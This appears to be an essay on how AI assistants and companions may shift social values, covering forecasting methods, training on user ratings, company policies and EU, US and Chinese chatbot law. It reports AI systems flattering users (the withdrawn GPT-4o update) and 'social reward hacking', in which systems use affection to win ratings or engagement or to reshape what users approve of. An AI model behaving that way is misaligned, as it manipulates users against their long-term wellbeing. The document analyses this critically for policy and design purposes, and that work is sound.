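| Design of the assistant | Friends value effort | Friends value speed | Friends value only calls and visits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends replies by itself | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
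| Drafts replies for the user to edit | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Only reminds the user to reply | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If friends value effort today, reminders suit present values best. Van der Weij and colleagues advise choosing the option with the highest average score, which here is the assistant that sends replies by itself. But they also say a robust design should be "good enough" under every set of values, and this assistant scores only 2 if friends still value effort in the future. The drafting assistant never scores below 5. The two rules can therefore conflict, and the choice between them depends on how bad the worst result would be. An average also gives every set of values equal weight, however unlikely some are.

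Because designers can't foresee everything, Van der Weij and colleagues recommend that they test prototypes on a small scale and keep monitoring values for as long as the product is in use. The tool ValueMonitor traces values in texts about a technology, even when the texts don't name those values. Large surveys such as the World Values Survey track changes in whole societies. These methods help designers keep up with people's values but, like adaptive alignment, don't help them decide when they should.

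### How far ahead to look

The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts that anticipating the effects of technology has a partly deserved bad reputation. People have exaggerated both promises and dangers, and have tried to deduce a technology's effects on society from its internal properties alone. But he thinks anticipation is unavoidable when progress is fast, discoveries may reach the public soon, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence which of them occurs. He argues that AI meets these conditions, though he grants that the claim about discoveries reaching the public soon is contentious.

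Lazar's remedy is to stay within the "technological horizon", the possible worlds we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI systems and institutions. He asks which features of a plausible next system would make particular good or bad outcomes more likely, given the society it will enter, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users will enter an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they may concentrate power further. Lazar presents this as one hazard to design against, and other forces may outweigh it.

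An assistant that answers friends' messages is well within this horizon. What friendship would be like after assistants had maintained it for thirty years is probably not, because Lazar's method keeps the surrounding society roughly constant, and people's values are part of that society. The method is therefore better suited to the first effects of a technology than to a long chain of moral changes. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of only

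0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Lazar relaxes the restriction for AI that would transform every part of society, because assuming that everything else stays the same would be the greater error in that case. He suggests tracing step by step how present society could turn into a different one. He also thinks such AI may be near enough to anticipate, because it will probably resemble existing systems, but he acknowledges that experts disagree.

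Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, put less weight on foresight and more on the capacity to respond. Their process has four stages: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. They illustrate it with an imaginary chatbot that the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers to veterans waiting for a counsellor. In planning, the developers decide whom to involve, including transgender veterans and social scientists. Together they foresee that veterans might rely on the chatbot and go to counselling less, or that the department might cite heavy use as a reason to cut in-person services. They then agree on safeguards against those cuts and on what to do if a conversation becomes an emergency. Finally, they evaluate how well they carried out the process.

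Katzman and colleagues argue that efforts to anticipate changes in values should not be judged by their accuracy, because a forecast of harm turns out false when developers act on it and prevent the harm.

This approach is hard to apply to changes in values because something has to trigger a response. If veterans came to regard talking to a person as unnecessary, they might not complain about losing the chance. One precaution would be to ask veterans and their families, before the chatbot's release, which changes they would regard as a loss, and to repeat the questions every year. Comparing the answers would show whether their views had changed, though not which views were right.

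### Whether any method has been right

There is little good evidence that any of these methods has correctly predicted a change in values. *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* describes the ambitious hypothesis behind the Dutch project on technomoral scenarios, that researchers could "plausibly predict" future controversies if they had a fairly clear idea of what would be technically feasible. The project matched historical cases with speculation about related technologies. Historical cases can show that a method helps explain the past, but they are weak evidence that it can predict the future, because the researchers already know the outcome.

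Lazar's best example of successful anticipation is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that machine learning could disadvantage minorities, proposed remedies and opposed the worst uses. Lazar credits them with reducing the harm, which is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without their warnings. The researchers also judged the technology by an existing value, equal treatment, so the case doesn't show that anyone can foresee a new value. Lazar also lists failures, such as the prediction that personalised feeds would inevitably trap people in echo chambers. Those forecasts concerned what people would see and believe, which may be easier to predict than what they will value.

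Most scenario writers say they don't aim to predict, and Hopster notes that attempts to predict complex social change have often been hubristic. But if no outcome could count against a set of scenarios, it's hard to tell a good set from a bad one. The three endings for the duty to reply, and the possibility that nothing changes, cover most of what could happen, so few outcomes could count against them.

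Researchers could test the method by publishing scenarios with dates and observable signs. If a scenario predicts that people will stop feeling a duty to write their own condolence messages, a sign might be that most people surveyed in 2030 see nothing wrong with one written by an AI assistant. The scenarios would have to be more accurate than a forecast of no change and the guesses of people who hadn't used the method. Researchers could also use Google Glass as a test, by checking whether the ideas of privacy that people expressed in 2013 match the objections, or lack of objections, to the camera glasses that companies have sold since.

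To test whether anticipation makes design teams better able to respond to problems, researchers could randomly assign some teams to use an anticipation method and compare how soon each team noticed and corrected problems. This would avoid judging methods by the accuracy of their forecasts, which look wrong when the predicted harm is prevented.

### Speculation, bias and capture

In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology would begin with "if" a technology became possible, and a few sentences later discuss its consequences as though it were on its way. Attention to imaginary problems can also distract from real ones. Lazar replies that a forecast can remain explicitly conditional, and that whether one concern displaces another is an empirical question. The first reply works only if readers remember the condition, which is difficult when a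 scenario is a vivid story about a friend's dead father. Giving the story several endings helps, because readers can't mistake all of them for the future.

Experts also tend to foresee what they know about. Katzman and colleagues report that technical researchers concentrate on harms from system errors and overlook social effects. *Governing AI Proactively* (Katzman, 2025) describes workshops in which members of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, who want local control over food, considered technologies such as composting robots and a data dashboard for the city. They foresaw that such systems could reduce farmers' autonomy and suppress cultural farming practices, and they kept asking who would make the decisions. An engineer might easily have missed these soft impacts. The participants have interests and blind spots too, so their forecasts may be wrong, but including a wider range of people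 makes it less likely that everyone will miss the same thing.

Capture by developers is harder to prevent. Katzman and colleagues cite research showing that companies tend to limit their assessments to risks that are cheap to address and don't affect profits. A company may also carry out an impressive foresight exercise and change nothing. They argue that even a superficial assessment leaves documents that outsiders can later use to dispute a claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. They also propose giving unions and community organisations legal means to challenge companies, and protecting employees who report risks.

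A company can ignore a forecast of how values will change, but it can also use the forecast to encourage that change. If its researchers conclude that people will stop minding automated replies once enough of their friends send them, the company could treat this as a warning or as a marketing plan. Publishing the scenarios wouldn't prevent their use in marketing, but it would let the people whose friendships are at stake debate the possible outcomes before the company chooses one.

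## Company practice and law

A forecast of how values will change protects people only if a company acts on it, either voluntarily when training and testing its AI system or because the law requires it. Training mostly deals with single replies, and the law mostly deals with single acts and identifiable victims, so both have trouble addressing harm that builds up slowly.

### Training on immediate approval

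Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual replies. If Maria approves of a reply that blames her sister and then doesn't phone her sister for weeks, the training data contain only Maria's approval, with nothing about the weeks that followed and no rating from her sister.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew because the model flattered users. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it explained that this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured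 sycophancy.

The flattery was so blatant that users complained within days, but they might not complain about a model that made them slightly less patient with their friends over a year.

Collecting ratings months later wouldn't solve the problem by itself. As the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, a system that plans for later approval can get higher ratings by changing what people approve of. A company would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's changed standards, such as whether the user's friends think their friendship has got worse.

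### Socioaffective alignment

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argued in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025) that this is not enough in a long relationship, because the relationship influences what the person wants. Socioaffective alignment concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting that it and its user create together.

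They most want to prevent "social reward hacking". A system does this when it uses social cues, such as affection or flattery, to get something its training rewards, such as a high rating or a longer conversation, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. If affectionate replies keep people talking and training rewards long conversations, the system will become more affectionate even if nobody intends it.

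Kirk and her co-authors focus on conflicts within one person. Someone may want comfort tonight but also want to get better at coping alone. They may welcome some influence on their choices but still want to make those choices themselves. They may enjoy a companion that is always available and also want human friendships, which take more effort. To judge such conflicts, Kirk and her co-authors use self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships.

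This gives designers something to measure besides approval, but it doesn't tell them how to weigh what a user wants tonight against what they will want next year. Pettigrew faced the same problem in averaging a person's earlier and later values. The approach also centres on the user. Maria's sister counts to the extent that their relationship matters to Maria, and a system could serve every user's long-term wishes while what a whole town expected of friendship changed.

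### What companies state and test

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The company defined worrying reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

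OpenAI then tested its models on difficult conversations about emotional reliance. By its own automated scoring, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. The company said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for later models. Such a test measures whether replies follow the company's policy. A user could receive only replies that follow it, including mentions of friends and family, and still see their friends less.

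The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 rejects flattery and optimising for engagement or reliance, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, a user who wants working code may be happy to rely on Claude without ever learning to program, but one who has asked to learn would object. The document also warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could add up across conversations to a large effect on society.

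In a December 2025 post, Anthropic described testing whether its newer models could correct course in real conversations where an older model had been sycophantic. They did so in only 10 to 37 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This test is more realistic than asking a fresh question, because a long exchange influences the model's next reply. But it assesses only that reply and doesn't measure any effect on the user's life afterwards.

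Other companies have set different limits. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but its threshold concerns systems that could cause severe harm by changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, which is simpler than measuring how much of a relationship with a chatbot is too much because it removes the relationship altogether.

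All of these are voluntary, and a company can revise them when they become expensive. The study of Claude conversations comes closer to measuring effects on users, but it too examined each conversation separately.

### Existing EU law

Three parts of existing EU law could in principle cover slow harm. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the Act, says that such harm may accumulate over time and that the provider need not have intended it.

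The ban can therefore apply even when no single output is harmful. It still requires a technique, a changed decision and significant harm, and Maria's case may have none of them. Her assistant just agreed with her. She never decided to confide in her friends less, and nobody knows what she would have done without the assistant.

In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks that the AI Act recognise the psychological damage of dependency without requiring physical harm. Recital 29 of the Act already mentions psychological health, so the larger obstacle is showing that dependency amounts to significant harm and that a prohibited technique caused it.

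The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". The code of practice that many providers use to show compliance names harmful manipulation as one such risk. This duty could cover an effect on shared norms. However, it depends on a model's capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the relationship-seeking trial, Llama-3.1-70B, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

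6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the threshold, yet the warm version still increased people's attachment, so a system doesn't need to be very capable to have this effect.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers effects on a population more directly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how they affect public debate, minors and mental wellbeing, among other things, and must reduce the risks they find. Under the Act, a regulator can object to how a service works without identifying a harmful video. The European Commission (2026) reported that in February it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of its addictive design.

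The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public. A private conversation with an assistant does not do this, but a chatbot inside a social network is easier to cover under the DSA. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, concluded in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, though the AI Act, the DSA and data protection law might apply to them.

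### The proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, issued on 17 September 2026, is best known for limiting children's social media accounts, but Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots. According to Mondaq's *The EU’s KIDS Act*, the proposal defines a companion as AI that provides sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a social, emotional or interpersonal relationship. Chatbots limited to a specialised task, such as customer service, would generally fall outside the rules.

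Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would require providers to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relations where these are likely to create emotional dependencies. *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026) identifies this duty as the provision's main addition to existing law. Because the duty concerns the product's design, a regulator wouldn't first have to prove manipulation and significant harm under the AI Act.

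Providers would also have to test for risks to minors' wellbeing and development before release, and monitor harms afterwards. Small companies would be exempt only from the monitoring. In a social network or game, the chatbot could not start automatically or appear prominently, and minors would need an easy way to opt out. Zarkos points out that this part largely turns the Commission's non-binding DSA guidelines of 2025 into law. Children under 13 would need a guardian to enable access.

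None of this is law yet. National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* reports that the proposal had gone to national parliaments and was awaiting opinions from two EU advisory committees, after which Parliament and the Council would each work out a position. The article adds that if they adopted the proposal unchanged, most of it would apply six months after taking effect, and chatbot providers could be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

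### Telling dependency from attachment

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday. It says it missed the child, promises always to be there, and invites the child to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message may look harmless, but after some months the child may rely on the companion for support that people used to give.

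Article 14 could apply to this pattern if officials can tell dependency from ordinary attachment. Roeingh suggests some signs of trouble, such as a companion that acts upset when the child leaves, claims to be irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Each of these is visible in a single message, so a content rule could also catch them. Dependency is harder to identify when the companion does none of this and is simply pleasant every evening.

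The relationship-seeking trial distinguished liking from wanting, which offers one possible measure. A provider could follow consenting teenagers, with their parents' agreement, and check whether they come to miss the companion more while enjoying it less. This would miss some cases, because someone can also depend heavily on something they enjoy.

How a regulator interprets the word "likely" is just as important. Suppose two million minors use an AI companion and 1 per cent become dependent on it. Dependency is unlikely for any particular child, yet 20,000 children are dependent. A regulator who considers only the typical user will therefore pass a product that may fail when judged by its effect on the whole group.

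Current evidence doesn't show whether a chatbot's style makes people dependent on it. Zarkos cites an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2026) in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared written chatbot replies. The adolescents found a relational style more human, emotionally closer and more trustworthy than a transparent one. Those who preferred the relational style tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer family relationships. The experiment shows that style affects first impressions, and it may show which teenagers the relational style appeals to most.

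The rule is narrower than public statements have made it sound. According to Zarkos, the text doesn't forbid a human-like manner or emotional tone as such, and it would forbid a simulated friendship only if dependency were a likely result. But Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that chatbots could no longer play the role of "human friends" to minors.

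Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, although training can produce agreeable, human-like behaviour without anyone designing a "friend". This gap is smaller than it looks, because a provider whose model's behaviour breaks the rule has to change that behaviour, whether by retraining the model or some other way.

### The limit on memory

Article 14 would, by default, bar a chatbot from using information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later ones, except where necessary for the minor's safety. Roeingh explains the reason given in recital 32, which is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

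This part of Article 14 is the most clearly aimed at accumulation, and officials could check compliance without defining dependency. It removes one reason a series of chats feels like a relationship, since the chatbot would have no record of yesterday's argument unless the child mentioned it. But a long conversation could still escalate, and children could become attached to a chatbot's familiar manner even if it stored nothing about them.

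The safety exception is hard to apply. Roeingh notes that a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts last night may need the system to remember them today. The provider then has to keep the earlier conversation, or at least a warning derived from it, and decide which facts matter for safety. A child's loneliness might count as a safety concern, but it is also what a companion would use to deepen the bond.

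### An off switch for adults

Adults would get weaker protection under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission presented on 11 November 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), adults would be able to switch off certain features that encourage excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and simulated relationships. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal, which takes about 17 months on average. The Act would apply a year after entering into force.

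The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes several members of the European Parliament who want stronger rules. Kathleen Van Brempt objected that an off switch puts the responsibility on users, when addictive features are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants these features to stay off until a user explicitly turns them on. That would help people whose assistant acts like a companion when they never wanted one, but it would do less for people who download an app to have a relationship, since they would turn the feature on.

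The proposal also contains a general ban on manipulative interfaces. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would apply to any trader with an online interface and cover designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. Consumer law might therefore apply to a design that manipulates Maria into renewing a subscription, but it is much less suited to advice that damages her relationship with her sister without costing her money.

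### State laws in America

American states have moved faster. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the laws that twelve states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026) also mentions recent legislation in New Jersey, which is not among the twelve.

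All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Disclosure can prevent deception, but it doesn't prevent attachment. Participants in the relationship-seeking trial became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Crisis procedures usually respond to what someone has just written, but Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require providers to escalate their response to people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

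Ten of the twelve add protections for minors, generally including reasonable measures against manipulation and emotional dependency. Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if the provider can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, even if none has happened.

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a second, stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that the law defines a dozen unsafe features and prohibits them in conversations with anyone under 18. A companion chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not flatter the child or encourage secrecy. The state's attorney general can seek damages, the closure of the chatbot and the destruction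 of data.

New York's law is easier to enforce than the EU proposal because an official can point to a forbidden message. But because it applies to individual messages, it may miss a series that is harmful even though each message is permitted. The law works best if the harm comes from the forbidden messages, which is plausible for flattery and secrecy.

A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did to reduce those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could find a pattern in a year of records that no single conversation reveals. But if the company measured only the quality of replies, an auditor who checks its work may learn only that the replies were good.

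Two bills in Congress also address risks that can grow with use over time. Senate bill S. 4199 includes a finding that long conversations weaken safeguards for minors (govinfo). In July, Whitford (2026) reported on a House bill from two Democrats that would require developers to regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence.

### China's rules

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed dependency in adults as well as children. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or encourage addiction. It also required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

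Assessing each user's dependence addresses accumulated harm more directly than most of the American rules do. But it also requires a company to continuously monitor users' emotions during private conversations, and a more accurate assessment would be more useful for manipulating them.

| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Whom it protects | What an official would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Everyone | A technique, a changed decision and significant harm |
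| DSA risk assessments | In force | Users of very large platforms and search engines, and the public | The service's effects on a population |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Minors | A design's likely effect on dependency |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Consumers | Manipulative design, and whether adults can switch features off |
| Twelve state laws | Three in force, nine from 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors in ten | Notices, crisis procedures and safeguards |
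| New York's second law | From 1 January 2027 | Minors | Forbidden features and messages |
| California's audit law | Signed in September 2026 | Minors | The developer's risk assessment |
| China's rules | In force | Everyone | In the draft, how the provider handled signs of dependence |

### What lawsuits can reach

A private plaintiff must usually show that they suffered a recognised injury and that the defendant caused it. The best-known cases therefore concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a close bond with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that the product was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

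Such a lawsuit can cover harm that built up over months, as long as it ended in an injury to a particular person. The plaintiff can present the whole history of conversations and doesn't have to identify a single reply that caused the injury. A court can also order the company to hand over internal documents, which may show what it knew about users' attachment. But the company can argue that the injury had other causes, such as earlier depression or trouble at school.

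Maria's friend would have little chance in court. Courts don't award damages for hearing fewer confidences, and she could hardly prove that an assistant was responsible. A new right to sue doesn't remove this difficulty if the law still requires an injury, as California's first companion-chatbot law does. Class actions let many people combine small losses, but only if their claims have enough in common. They would be poorly suited to a case against an assistant that made some users more dependent, helped others and left most unaffected.

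Governments can sue without presenting a particular victim's case. The Associated Press reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. If they win, a court could order changes that protect people who would never have sued. The states still have to prove that OpenAI broke those laws, and a gradual change in what friends expect of each other is not by itself a violation.

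The EU's Digital Fairness Act would let consumers, organisations and competitors bring claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). An organisation can act for people whose individual losses are small. But because it would be enforcing rules against unfair commercial practices, it would have to connect the harm to how a company treated its customers.

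### Objections to regulating relationships

Critics of these laws have good reason to complain about vague terms. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot that tells a pupil an essay is excellent may be flattering the pupil or judging the essay accurately, and one that recommends one novel over another sounds as if it has an opinion. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold towards every teenager, or stop serving teenagers.

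Making it difficult for teenagers to confide in chatbots would have drawbacks. Some have nobody they trust with a particular problem, and putting it into words with a chatbot may make it easier to tell an adult later. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* reports a 2025 survey in which about 79 per cent of 1,279 British teenagers had used an AI companion, and argues that the companion's role as a confidant matters more than romance. On those figures, a rule that made confiding difficult would affect far more children than a rule against AI girlfriends.

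Legislators can reduce the vagueness by publishing examples, and they can revise rules as evidence arrives. The KIDS Act would let the Commission amend certain requirements and would provide for a review by August 2030. Given the Collingridge dilemma, adopting a revisable rule is better than waiting for proof of long-term harm. A company would still need to know what the rule requires when it releases a product.

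Paternalism is a stronger objection when the users are adults. It's odd for a state to let adults join a demanding religious order or stay in an unequal marriage but protect them from a friendly chatbot. An adult who understands the product and still wants it has a strong claim to be left alone. That claim weakens if the attachment grows while the enjoyment fades, or if the company hides what it knows. These are reasons for clear warnings, an easy way to leave, and perhaps keeping simulated affection off until the user turns it on, but they don't justify forbidding it to adults.

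A state that protects relationships also has to decide which relationships are worth protecting. China's draft rules required training data to conform to "core socialist values", so a rule against manipulation was also a way to promote the government's own values. Democracies make such choices too. A law that discourages emotional dependence on AI but not on a spouse seems to favor Sætra's view over Danaher's on whether a machine can be a good companion.

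A legislature can partly avoid taking sides by relying on a reason both sides could accept: the company can change or withdraw a companion overnight, as Replika's users discovered, and may profit from users' reluctance to leave. That justifies rules about notice, exit and conflicts of interest, whatever one thinks of the relationship, but it doesn't give the state authority to decide how much people ought to value human company. In the United States, rules about what a chatbot may say also face a constitutional objection on free speech grounds. In Garcia's case, the judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree.

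### Harms that remain uncovered

Almost none of these rules cover an adult who gradually stops confiding in friends. The AI Act would apply only if there were both a prohibited technique and significant harm, and most of the American duties beyond disclosure and crisis procedures concern minors. The European off switch would not affect practical uses, such as asking for a recipe, because they involve no simulated relationship to switch off. Practical use may be what displaced contact with others in the trial in which people gave up AI.

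People who don't use these systems have even less protection, because the tests and audits examine effects on users. The DSA's risk assessments come closest to covering shared norms, because they include effects on a population. Extending them to widely used assistants would be sensible, especially if companies had to survey users' friends and let independent researchers check the results. But a regulator that found people expected less of their friends would still have to decide whether this was a harm. It could more easily defend measures that keep the change reversible than an order to restore the old expectations.

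Article 50 of the AI Act might help Ana, who received an automated reply when her father died. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If Maria's assistant replied by itself, Ana can argue that she was dealing directly with an AI and should have been told. If the assistant only drafted the message and Maria sent it, Ana was dealing with Maria, and the duty probably doesn't apply.
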